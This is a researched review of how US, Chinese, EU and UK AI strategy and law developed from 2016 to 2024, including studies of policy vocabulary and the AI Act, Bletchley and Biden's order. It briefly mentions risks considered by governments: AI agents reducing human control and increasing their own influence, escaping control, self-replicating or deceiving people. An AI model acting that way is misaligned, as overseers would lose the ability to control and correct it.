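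The safety strategy's summary may have lost its condition only through editing, because the 2019 plan cut nearly every summary to a single instruction. The full chapter kept all five research topics, including long-term safety and value alignment, and gained an opening part on robust and trustworthy systems. A new statement in the introduction that the plan does not recommend "policy or regulatory actions" is stronger evidence of a change in attitude. In 2016 the companion report dealt with regulation, but the 2019 plan had no such companion.

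The 2023 edition returned the focus to people, calling for research that "protects people's rights and safety". It kept the heading on ethical, legal and societal implications but made mitigating risks the aim. It also promised continued American leadership. That theme is constant across the three editions, while the emphasis on risk changes with the administration.

A fourth edition has been pending since 2025. In April of that year NITRD (2025), the office that coordinates federal computing research, asked the public how to rewrite "the previous administration's" plan so that the United States could become the "unrivaled world leader" in AI. Its notice mentions dominance, innovation, national security and human flourishing, but not safety. The government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, also called for a new research plan, but none appears to have come out since. In August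 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House science office still owed an AI plan, possibly this one.

### Counting "American" and "leadership"

The main quantitative study of this period is by Hine and Floridi. They collected 16 American documents from 2016 to 2021: three from the Obama administration, ten from Trump's first term, two versions of the National Security Commission's final report, and a bill introduced under Biden. They also collected four national Chinese documents, including the 2017 plan and the Three-Year Action Plan that followed it, and 28 from Chinese provinces and cities.

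They took the 20 words with the highest tf-idf scores in each document and built a list of more than 90 words from the most frequent of these. Then they used a test of proportions to compare each word's share of different American texts. They did not track the Chinese texts over time, because China had not changed its ruling party.

The clearest result is that "American", "leadership" and "partnerships" appear significantly more often in two Trump-era documents, presumably the 2019 edition of the research plan and a progress report of the same year, than in the 2016 plan on which they were based. One document also used "federal" and "economy" more, and the other "R&D" and "innovation". Some technical words became less common, including "system" in one and "research" in the other, although Hine and Floridi note that the rise of "R&D" may account for part of the drop in "research".

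Chance is unlikely to explain the words that rose in both documents, even though testing more than 90 words at the usual threshold would produce four or five false positives per comparison. Names are a bigger problem, because Trump's order has "American Leadership" in its title and launched an "American AI Initiative", so every reference to either raises the counts without any new argument. "Partnerships" probably rose because of the new strategy on that subject. The figures show that official vocabulary changed, but they overstate how far officials changed their reasoning.

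The list also included "safe" and "safety", but Hine and Floridi mention neither among the words whose use changed significantly, which fits the continuity of the safety chapter. They also report a significant fall in ethics-related terms between the Obama and Trump administrations. The list does not include "ethics" or "ethical", so this finding must rest on words such as "diversity", "privacy" and "responsible". It agrees with their reading of the documents, in which Obama's officials wanted AI developed "by and for diverse populations" and the main Trump documents scarcely mentioned bias or inclusion.

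They also counted how often each country named the other. Converted to term rates, the American counts of "China" are:

- 1.3 per 10,000 words in Obama's December 2016 report on automation and the economy (3 mentions, in a discussion of students' mathematical ability)
- 8.1 in the National Security Commission's full report (205 mentions)
- 19 in the separate executive summary of that report (6 mentions)

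Only one of the four national Chinese documents, a white paper on technical standards, mentions America. It does so 8 times, or 2.5 per 10,000 words, usually alongside the EU or Japan or in connection with the American standards institute. Two local plans also mention America, but only in references to the Cleveland Medical Center and Utah State University.

This asymmetry is real but partly an effect of which documents were selected. The high American figures come from a commission on national security, and the Chinese collection contains nothing comparable. Silence about America also doesn't mean indifference to it, because a count of country names misses discussion of competition that names no competitor. In its 2017 plan, quoted by Bareis and Katzenbach, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and noted that the major developed countries were treating AI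 as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and security.

Hine and Floridi describe the Chinese documents as more consistent because seven words appeared in the top-20 lists of at least three-quarters of them, while no word did so among the American ones. That threshold is easy to reach when one document implements another, whereas the American texts came from three administrations and from both Congress and the executive. Hine and Floridi also ran the texts through Google's sentiment tool, which rated the Chinese documents largely positive and the American ones more balanced but more densely emotional. It is unclear how comparable such scores are across two languages.

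### Copying in China, disagreement in Washington

To see how local governments reused the central government's wording, Hine and Floridi searched the 28 local plans for passages that matched the Three-Year Action Plan, counting a passage as a match if at least 70 per cent of its characters were the same. They found 418 matches of four characters or more, after excluding 126 instances of the phrase "by 2020". Many were headings or stock ideological phrases, but some local governments had copied whole passages. Shenzhen and Nansha, a district of Guangzhou, copied a section on healthcare research, and Guangzhou and Hubei copied one on building new industries.

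The total of 418 is weaker evidence than the long copied passages, because four Chinese characters may be only two words. Hine and Floridi suggest that local governments may have been complying superficially to show loyalty to the Communist Party. Copying could equally be the quickest way to carry out an instruction. What the local governments did afterwards is better evidence of their motives, and the results were uneven. Hunan set a target of 10 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2021 and appears to have reached it a year early. Heilongjiang, a poorer province, aimed for 5 billion by 2020, but a 2019 proposal by a minor political party listed shortages of research capacity, infrastructure and investment there. Hine and Floridi also cite a calculation that the regional targets added up to more than twice the national one. Inflated targets and copied paragraphs may both reflect officials'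 wish to please the central government.

Hine and Floridi compared US Executive Order 13859 with the two congressional documents in their collection from Trump's first term, a House resolution and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The congressional texts used significantly more ethics-related terms and fewer rhetorical flourishes. Hine and Floridi see this as a disconnect between the president's rhetoric and the legislature's work.

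The choice of texts exaggerates the gap, since the House resolution was written to support guidelines for the ethical development of AI. The Act, which became law in January 2021, is better evidence. It provided for technology ethics fellowships, equitable access to AI education in schools and research on AI's ethical and social effects. Someone judging American policy by the president's order alone would not have expected these provisions.

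Hine and Floridi attribute the differences between the two countries to their philosophies, connecting American faith in markets and invention with the Protestant work ethic, and Chinese concern for stability with Confucian ideas of harmony. Their word counts do not test this explanation, and it accounts poorly for China's ambition to lead the world, as they partly concede. A simpler explanation for much of the contrast is that China's central government was instructing provinces, while the Trump administration was addressing voters and companies.

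### One story, several futures

Bareis and Katzenbach found a similar picture of leadership in a close reading of American, Chinese, French and German documents. The same argument appears in all four countries: AI is a historic revolution that nobody can stop, a country that fails to adopt it will lose its prosperity and security, and the outcome is uncertain, so national leaders must act.

They point out that the steps contradict each other. If the technology is unstoppable, it is hard to see what leaders can still decide. The contradiction is useful to governments, though, because it lets them present the adoption of AI as settled and limit debate, including debate about safety, to how to adopt it.

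The four governments described futures that were much less alike. German officials concentrated on manufacturing and tied AI to self-determination and social participation. President Emmanuel Macron presented France as a moral guardian that would use AI for health and clean transport and prevent technology from becoming a means of authoritarian control. In the American documents, free markets would empower workers and industry once government had removed obstacles. In the Chinese documents, AI would spread throughout society and make it easier to govern.

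These portraits rest on selected quotations, with no counts to show how typical each one is. They compare different types of document, and a presidential speech like Macron's will sound more visionary than an administrative plan in any country. The American portrait also depends on the period covered, since Bareis and Katzenbach analysed four documents from Trump's first term and one from Biden's, but neither of the Obama administration's October 2016 reports. Including those two reports would have made the American vision more about diversity and less about patriotism, though still about staying ahead.

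## 2019–2022: From ethical principles to draft law

In April 2018 the European Commission promised ethics guidelines for AI and reviews of existing law. Three years later it proposed an AI law with bans, duties for companies and fines. It used the phrase "trustworthy AI" for both the guidelines and the law. China also began writing binding rules in these years, while Britain and the United States issued principles that placed no duties on companies.

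### The expert group and its missing red lines

The phrase entered EU policy through the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people whom the Commission appointed in June 2018. The group's coordinator, Smuha (2019), explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that it had two tasks, to write ethics guidelines and to recommend policies and investments. It published a draft of the guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text in April 2019.

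The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. It translated this definition into seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability, and added a checklist that companies could use to assess themselves. The guidelines imposed no duties, set no deadlines and had no regulator to enforce them.

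The group had originally planned to go further, and asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, lists some of their proposals: research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that hide what they are. The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

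Metzinger and Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC blamed industry members for the deletion. Companies supplied 23 of the 52 experts, or 26 with their lobby associations, while only four members were specialists in ethics. Metzinger and Pachl had lost the argument, however, and the lobbyist whom Pachl singled out declined to comment. Academics were behind another cut. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group when Metzinger and others wanted a section on the long-term danger of AI systems that become independent of people. The danger ended up in a footnote, which adds that many members thought it unrealistic.

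Metzinger described the whole exercise as "ethics washing", meaning that companies debate ethics to delay or prevent laws. In a commentary reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls the slogan of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy, but rates the guidelines the best in the world.

Some evidence supports the charge of delay. The group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would finish the guidelines late. But the guidelines did not prevent a law, and the Commission later took most of the law's technical requirements from them.

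### How risk became a legal category

Ursula von der Leyen intended to propose AI rules within her first 100 days as Commission president, according to Hunton's *European Commission Publishes Plans for Regulation of AI*. She took office on 1 December 2019. Within the 100 days, the Commission published a white paper setting out options for a law. It published the proposal on 21 April 2021, more than 500 days into her term.

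The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes an "ecosystem of excellence", which covers research centres, skills and investment and aims to attract over €20 billion a year, and an "ecosystem of trust", which covers regulation. The Commission argued that a lack of trust was holding back the use of AI, so good rules would increase demand and safety would also serve competitiveness. Much of its case for combining the two ecosystems rested on this claim, for which it cited no source. If the claim is wrong, the two aims can conflict, and the Commission would have to choose between them.

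The white paper also gave the word "risk" a new job. In the 2018 strategy and the guidelines, risks were mostly things to worry about and reduce. Now the Commission wanted to use the level of risk to decide who would have legal duties. It noted that Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed five levels, running from no regulation for the most harmless systems to a complete ban for the most dangerous. The Commission itself suggested two, high-risk and everything else. An application would normally have to pass two tests to count as high-risk:

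- Its sector is one where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy.
- The particular use is also likely to create significant risks. A flaw in a hospital's appointment system, for example, would usually not qualify.

Recruitment and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, would count as high-risk in any sector.

The trial of the voluntary checklist gave the Commission an argument for legislating. More than 350 organisations tested the checklist in the second half of 2019. Their feedback showed that existing law already covered several of the seven requirements, but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight.

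Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* reports complaints from some members of the expert group that the white paper was too vague and noncommittal and mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals. According to CMS's *High-risk AI*, a leaked draft dealt with surveillance technology more fully than the published version.

The 2021 proposal answered part of this criticism. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* reports 1,215 responses to its consultation, 352 of them from business, and says that most respondents explicitly supported a risk-based approach. The Commission compared options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for every AI system, and chose mandatory rules for high-risk systems with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. The board that reviews the Commission's impact assessments gave a negative opinion in December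 2020 and a positive one on a revised version three months later.

The proposal has three tiers:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Commission proposed to ban certain kinds of manipulation, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, the police use of live biometric identification in public places.
- **High risk.** Providers would have to meet mandatory requirements and have their systems assessed before selling them. This tier covers safety components of products that already need an outside assessment, and a list of other uses that mainly affect fundamental rights.
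- **Low or minimal risk.** Most systems would face no new duties, though people would have to be told when they were interacting with some of them. Later summaries often count these transparency duties as a fourth tier.

The proposal turned two of Metzinger's four red lines, citizen scoring and facial identification, into prohibitions, with exceptions for the second. It required disclosure of hidden AI rather than banning it. Neither the white paper nor the proposal covered autonomous weapons, because both excluded military uses.

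The high-risk requirements follow the guidelines closely:

| 2019 guidelines | 2020 white paper | 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and accuracy | Robustness, accuracy and security |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data | Data and data governance |
| Transparency | Information to be provided | Transparency and information to users |
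| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Representative training data | Quality of data sets |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No matching requirement | No matching requirement |
| Accountability | Record-keeping | Documentation and record-keeping |

A system's intended purpose decides its tier. This gives companies some certainty, but the list of high-risk uses can cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. The scheme also had no obvious place for general-purpose models, a gap that legislators had to fill before they adopted the final Act in 2024.

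Unlike the guidelines, the proposal was meant to become binding law, though it had no legal force in 2021. National authorities would supervise companies, a European Artificial Intelligence Board would coordinate the authorities, and fines could reach €30 million or 6 per cent of annual turnover, whichever was higher, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU's New Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The Commission estimated that each member state would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff, a small number for a law covering every sector.

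The Commission's proposal included bans and safety requirements, but it was also a market measure from the beginning. The Commission based it mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market and named the proper functioning of that market as the primary objective. It argued that separate national rules would fragment trade in AI.

### Did the EU's language change, or only the kind of document?

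The topic-model study by Golpayegani and colleagues measures the EU's shift most directly. It compares four texts the expert group published in 2019 and 2020 with the final AI Act and three official documents that apply it, all from 2024 and 2025. The researchers split each document into sentences and ran the model on each one separately.

The early texts mainly discussed ethical AI, data governance and risks, especially to vulnerable groups. Later texts focused mainly on enforcement, documentation, risk assessment and how to divide responsibility between those who develop, supply and use a system. The researchers describe a move from "aspirational ethical AI" to "operationalised legal AI". Attention to the environment and the future of work declined.

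Much of this reflects the change from an outside group's advice to a law and its official guidance. The early texts supplied 76 clusters and the later ones 151, of which 132 came from the Act and the guidelines on its prohibitions. The selection leaves out the 2020 white paper and the 2021 proposal, the two documents in which the Commission moved from ethics to law.

The white paper allows a rough check because it is no more binding than the expert group's guidelines. It already proposes mandatory requirements and a legal test for high risk, and it discusses whether authorities can enforce existing rules. Some of the shift therefore came before the type of document changed. The further increase in legal vocabulary between the white paper and the Act probably mostly reflects how laws are drafted.

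The decline of environmental themes also looks different when only Commission documents are compared. *The Making of Trustworthy and Competitive Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis on four Commission communications and the white paper, covers 2018 to 2021 and identifies eight ways in which the Commission presented AI as a problem. Safety, ethics, law, competitiveness and leadership stood out, while ecological, socioeconomic and educational concerns received less emphasis. The Commission therefore seems never to have given the environment much weight in its AI policy. The expert group did, and its requirement on well-being is the only one without a counterpart in the table above.

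Golpayegani and colleagues found that risk was one of two themes that stayed constant throughout. But risk had changed from a reason for concern into a test of whether a company needs an assessment. This was the most important change of the period for companies, and the theme counts do not show it.

### Threat and necessity

*Artificial intelligence and European identity* examines references to Europe's history, values and purposes in nine strategy documents, 71 speeches and 67 press releases issued by the Commission from April 2018 to May 2021. It finds that the Commission presented AI as both a threat to European identity and a necessity for it. AI could violate rights such as privacy and non-discrimination, but Europe supposedly needed it to stay prosperous, treat disease and fight climate change. The Commission linked the two claims by arguing that if Europe did not lead in AI, it would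 depend on technology built by others with less regard for its values.

The terms "trustworthy" and "human-centric" were meant to resolve the tension, but the study concludes that the Commission mostly repeated them without defining them or showing what made them distinctively European. That is a fair description of the speeches, but 138 of the 147 texts were speeches or press releases, which rarely define their terms. The seven requirements did give "trustworthy" specific content, much of which was in a draft law by 2021. The study's finding about threat and necessity is better supported, because the white paper makes both arguments on its first page.

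Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, describe a similar combination in earlier texts. They coded 49 documents, dated 2016 to 2018, from the EU, the United States and international organisations. Governance works as a frame in these documents. The diagnosis is that a few large companies control AI, and the remedy is a more active state and wider public participation. The state is expected both to promote AI and to guarantee protection against its risks. The documents contain little on how participation would work when interests conflict or when industry captures the process, and the researchers give the EU's expert group as an example of both dangers.

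The collection mixes governments with think tanks, consultancies and campaigners. The quotations that present the state as a promoter come from official or government-commissioned reports in France, the United States and Sweden. Those that present it as a guarantor come from a report for a British parliamentary group and from an academic panel, and the complaint about corporate power comes mostly from advisory bodies and researchers. Governments may have shared these views, but the published quotations do not show that they did, so the study is better evidence of what people were asking governments to do just before the EU started to draft its law.

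### Principles and rules outside the EU

The other three governments also published lists of principles in these years. Only China paired them with binding rules on companies.

| Document | Duty on companies | Deadline | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: governance principles (Jun 2019) | None | None | None |
| US: budget office memo (Nov 2020) | None | Agency plans by May 2021 | Existing agencies |
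| US: National Security Commission report (Mar 2021) | None | Military "AI-ready" by 2025 | None |
| UK: National AI Strategy (Sep 2021) | None | White paper by early 2022 | None new |
| China: ethical norms (Sep 2021) | None enforceable | None | None |
| China: recommendation algorithm rules (in force Mar 2022) | Yes | Registration within 10 working days | Internet regulator and three other bodies |
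| UK: "pro-innovation" paper (Jul 2022) | None | White paper later in 2022 | Existing regulators |
| US: Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (Oct 2022) | None | None | None |
| China: synthetic media rules (in force Jan 2023) | Yes | Registration within 10 working days | Internet regulator and two ministries |

China's principles and norms came from an expert committee under the science ministry. The eight principles of 2019 include fairness, privacy and a requirement that AI be *anquan* and controllable. The 2021 norms add instructions for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI, but neither text includes penalties.

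The binding rules came from a different institution, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. In September 2021 it and eight other bodies announced that they would build a system to govern algorithms within about three years. The rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in feeds and online shops, took effect in March 2022. Platforms had to let users switch off personalised recommendations, promote "mainstream" values, and stop using algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices. Services able to influence public opinion had to register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment. The synthetic media rules required providers to check users' identities and label generated content that might mislead the public.

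Some of these duties match the committee's principles on fairness and user rights. The duties on public opinion belong to an older tradition of internet control, in which *anquan* mostly means security, and a reader of the ethics documents alone would not have expected them. The State Council's 2017 plan was a better guide to coming regulation, since it had called for a first set of AI laws and regulations by 2025. The maximum fine for breaking the recommendation rules was 100,000 yuan, far below the EU's proposed €30 million, although the authorities could also order a service to stop updating.

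In November 2020, the US budget office issued a memo, as Trump's 2019 order had instructed, on how agencies should regulate private companies' use of AI. It told them to weigh costs and benefits, consider alternatives to regulation, and avoid a precautionary approach that would hold AI to an impossibly high standard. The European Commission also used the language of risk assessment that year, but to decide where new duties should start, while the budget office used it to remind agencies that they could tolerate some risks. The memo's only firm requirement was that agencies submit plans, which were due after Trump had left office.

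The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body with no power to impose policy, framed AI in terms of security and competitiveness. In its March 2021 report, it warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and it recommended large increases in research spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

The Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published on 4 October 2022, returned to protecting people. Its five principles start with "safe and effective systems" and include protection from algorithmic discrimination and a human alternative to automated decisions. Despite its title, it created no enforceable rights, and its own legal notice described it as non-binding and not government policy. Three days later, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment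 to China, which immediately affected companies such as Nvidia. Unlike the Blueprint's safety principles, these security restrictions were binding. They had causes beyond AI strategy, so they cannot be attributed entirely to the commission's report.

Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 was a ten-year plan to make the country a "global AI superpower". The government also said that it took seriously the long-term risk of general AI whose aims do not match people's, a risk of the kind that the EU's expert group had put in a footnote. It proposed no rule on that risk, but promised a white paper on AI governance by early 2022.

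In July 2022 the UK government published an interim paper on a "pro-innovation" approach in place of its delayed white paper. The interim paper rejected the EU's single fixed definition of AI and set out six principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, for existing regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom to interpret. The government did not initially plan to put the principles into law, and it wanted regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones. The white paper appeared in March 2023, about a year late.

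## 2023–2024: Frontier risk enters government strategy

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a year, all four governments had signed a text on the risk that AI might escape human control or cause catastrophic harm. Earlier strategies had mostly mentioned such risks only in research plans and footnotes.

The four governments acted on the new language in different ways. By the end of 2024, the United States was collecting safety-test results from developers under a defence law, and the EU had passed duties that would start in August 2025. Britain had argued for binding rules but had not written any, and China's binding rules dealt mostly with the content that chatbots produce.

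### Britain's white paper and its sequel

The UK government published its long-delayed white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023. A week earlier the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The white paper came before that argument reached ministers. In her foreword Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, listed physical harm, threats to national security and damage to mental health as the risks of AI, but warned that a "heavy-handed and rigid approach" could stifle innovation. The government planned no new legislation at first. Existing regulators would apply five principles, the first of them "safety, security and robustness", with no legal duty to do so, though the government expected to add one later.

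The tone changed within two months. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement included "existential threats" among the risks discussed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the government's consultation that developments since March included "heightened concern around societal-scale risks". Its submission, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, otherwise welcomed much of the white paper.

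In February 2024 the UK government replied to the consultation with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The reply is unusually easy to compare with the white paper, because the same department published both, eleven months apart, with forewords by the same minister, Donelan. She now sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and autonomy. "Autonomy" covered the fear that AI agents might actively reduce human control and increase their own influence, although the government added that the likelihood of this was debated.

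In its reply, the government also made a case for regulating developers, which the white paper's approach of regulating AI by its use did not provide for. A flaw in a general-purpose model can cause harm in many sectors at once, and no single regulator's remit covers the model. The government gave the hypothetical example of an accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool, which rejects a good candidate because the foreign model underneath it learned from biased hiring records. Equality law will usually hold the firm responsible, although the firm is poorly placed to find or fix the fault. Voluntary promises by developers would help, but the government doubted that they would last under intense competition and thought they would be harder to manage if more companies built such models.

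It therefore proposed that future duties should fall on the few developers of the most capable models, identified by the computing power used in training and by tests of dangerous capabilities. But it set no date, and Britain would legislate only "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

In 2023 the government had also anticipated a legal duty on existing regulators to consider the five principles, but it was now only keeping that duty under review. The Conservatives had introduced neither measure when they lost the July 2024 election, and the new Labour government promised a law of its own.

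### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Sunak's government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit aimed to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed a common text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

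The declaration defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, plus some dangerous narrow ones, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the category changes as the technology improves. The declaration refers to "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and attributes the danger both to misuse, a security concern, and to problems of control, a safety concern.

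The Bletchley Declaration imposed no duties on its signatories. They resolved to cooperate on research and to build "respective risk-based policies", which left each country free to classify risks under its own law. The declaration gave developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for testing but required no one to enforce it. China and the United States could therefore both sign it without changing their domestic policies.

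The summit's more lasting result was two government institutes. Britain turned the taskforce it had set up that spring with £100 million into the AI Safety Institute. In London on 1 November, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced an American counterpart, and the Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. The UK government told its institute to test advanced models, do research and share information. It stressed that the institute was "not a regulator" and would not certify any model as safe, since it was unclear that existing tests could justify doing so.

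Neither institute could test a company's models without its consent. At the summit, leading developers promised the British institute priority access, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American one in August 2024. In November and December 2024, the two institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. The two governments used public spending and voluntary agreements to do what they had announced at Bletchley.

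In February 2024, the British government's reply to the consultation used "safety" to mean preventing harm from AI and "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from interference such as cyberattacks. Criminal misuse of a model therefore counted as a safety problem. The government reversed that emphasis a year later, when it renamed the institute.

### What Biden's order required, and under what power

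President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the summit. Most of its text instructs federal agencies, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying mainly to government. That label is fair for the order as a whole, but it hides the part that mattered most to frontier developers. According to the text in the Federal Register, the commerce secretary had 90 days to require companies that were developing potential "dual-use foundation models", or intended to, to report:

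- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, developers had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Only self-replication concerns a model that might act without an attacker. Adding safeguards didn't exempt a company from reporting, because the definition covered models with dangerous abilities even if safeguards were meant to keep users from them.

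Until the Commerce Department chose better criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and computing power. A cluster of exactly that capacity would need at least eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

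The order required companies to report, but not to run a test, pass one or delay a release. This was still more than any other government then demanded of frontier developers, and more than the British or Bletchley texts had required in binding terms.

The legal basis of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI shows how a concern about safety became a matter of security. Congress had passed no AI safety law, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. He also used emergency economic powers, extending a national emergency over cyberattacks that dated from 2015, to have the Commerce Department propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. This is securitisation in a fairly literal sense, since the government used exceptional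 powers against a problem it described as a threat. Part of the reason may be practical, since these powers already existed.

The Commerce Department began collecting reports under the Defense Production Act in early 2024. It proposed a rule on foreign cloud customers that January and a permanent system of quarterly reports from developers in September, but had finalized neither when President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

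Biden had also ordered a national security memorandum on AI, with a draft due within 270 days. He signed it on 24 October 2024, about three months after the draft was due. Its full title lists American leadership first, national security objectives second and the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of AI third. The memorandum made the American AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing, and directed it to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release for capabilities that might threaten national security. It also directed intelligence agencies to protect American AI from foreign spying. An accompanying framework barred agencies from removing human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

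The institute's purpose had therefore moved towards security before Trump returned to office. The memorandum still treated safety as necessary for leadership, unlike the order Trump signed in January 2025.

### The AI Act's late chapter

EU member states had noticed the lack of rules on general-purpose models before ChatGPT drew wide attention to it. Their negotiating position, adopted a week after ChatGPT's release, would have let the Commission extend some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI later. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed direct duties for developers of foundation models.

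Concerns about competitiveness nearly kept these duties out of the AI Act. In November 2023, shortly after Bletchley, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules on foundation models with codes of conduct. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Under a compromise reached on 9 December, all providers of general-purpose models would have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

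Under the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. The American reporting threshold was ten times higher. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so it was probably above the European threshold and below the American one.

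The 2020 white paper and the 2021 proposal had mostly treated risk as a property of a use, such as recruitment or policing, but the new chapter treated it as a property of a model. The Act's preamble describes that risk partly in the words of the Bletchley Declaration, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also lists lower barriers to weapons development and self-replicating models, which had both appeared in Biden's order. The Parliament had already proposed the duties in June, before the summit, but the summit's language reached a statute within eight months.

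The preamble creates no duties, although courts can use it to interpret the law. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. As adopted, its bans would apply from February 2025, its duties on general-purpose models from August 2025 and most of its high-risk rules from August 2026. So at the end of 2024, the Act did not yet bind any developer of a frontier model.

### China's rules for services and its language for the world

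The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. It and six other bodies issued the final version in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", prevent illegal content and respect intellectual property. Services able to influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms, as under the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms.

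The regulators softened the draft considerably. It had required training data and output to be true and accurate, whereas the final measures call for providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. The final text also exempts research that offers no service to the Chinese public, and commits the state to giving development and *anquan* equal weight. The measures never mention training compute or dangerous capabilities. They require an assessment for a weak chatbot with a large audience but not for a very powerful model that stays inside a laboratory.

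China's international language was closer to Bletchley's. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports. The text, meant mainly for other governments, called for AI to remain under human control and for testing based on levels of risk. Alongside these safety provisions, it called for respect for national sovereignty and opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

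China's February 2024 technical requirements for generative AI services also addressed extreme risks. The document mostly covers training data and forbidden content, but one passage advises caution about AI that can deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and mentions biological and chemical weapons, without setting a test for any of these dangers.

In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a decision on reform that called for a supervision system for AI *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. The official English version uses "safety", but the context supports both translations, because the sentence begins with cybersecurity and the passage also covers food, medicines and biological hazards. The Central Committee outranks any ministry and its decisions guide later legislation, but this one put no duty on companies. Two months later a technical committee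 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which was voluntary.

| Instrument | What brings a developer or service within it | Main duty | Binding on companies at the end of 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Report training, security and test results | Yes |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Advanced capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | No, from August 2025 |
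| UK proposal of February 2024 | Training compute and capability tests | Undecided | No |
| China's generative AI measures | A service to the public, with more duties if it can influence opinion | Control content, undergo assessment, register algorithms | Yes |

### Do the EU, the United States and China mean the same thing by "safety"?

Guo and Zhang argue that the EU, the United States and China disagree more deeply than their shared vocabulary of these years suggests, because they regulate different things under the same word. Guo and Zhang use securitisation to explain how AI came to look like a threat. Officials then use categories, forms and procedures to fit the threat to their existing habits. Guo and Zhang call these habits institutional logics, and expected a legal and bureaucratic logic in the EU, a market logic in the United States and a state-centred logic in China.

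They tested this on official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but did not publish a full list. Using their 15-unit windows and NPMI scores, they ranked the words most closely tied to "safety", or to *anquan* in the Chinese texts. The top-ranked words were "health" in the EU (0.517), "robustness" in the United States (0.383) and "stability" in China (0.242).

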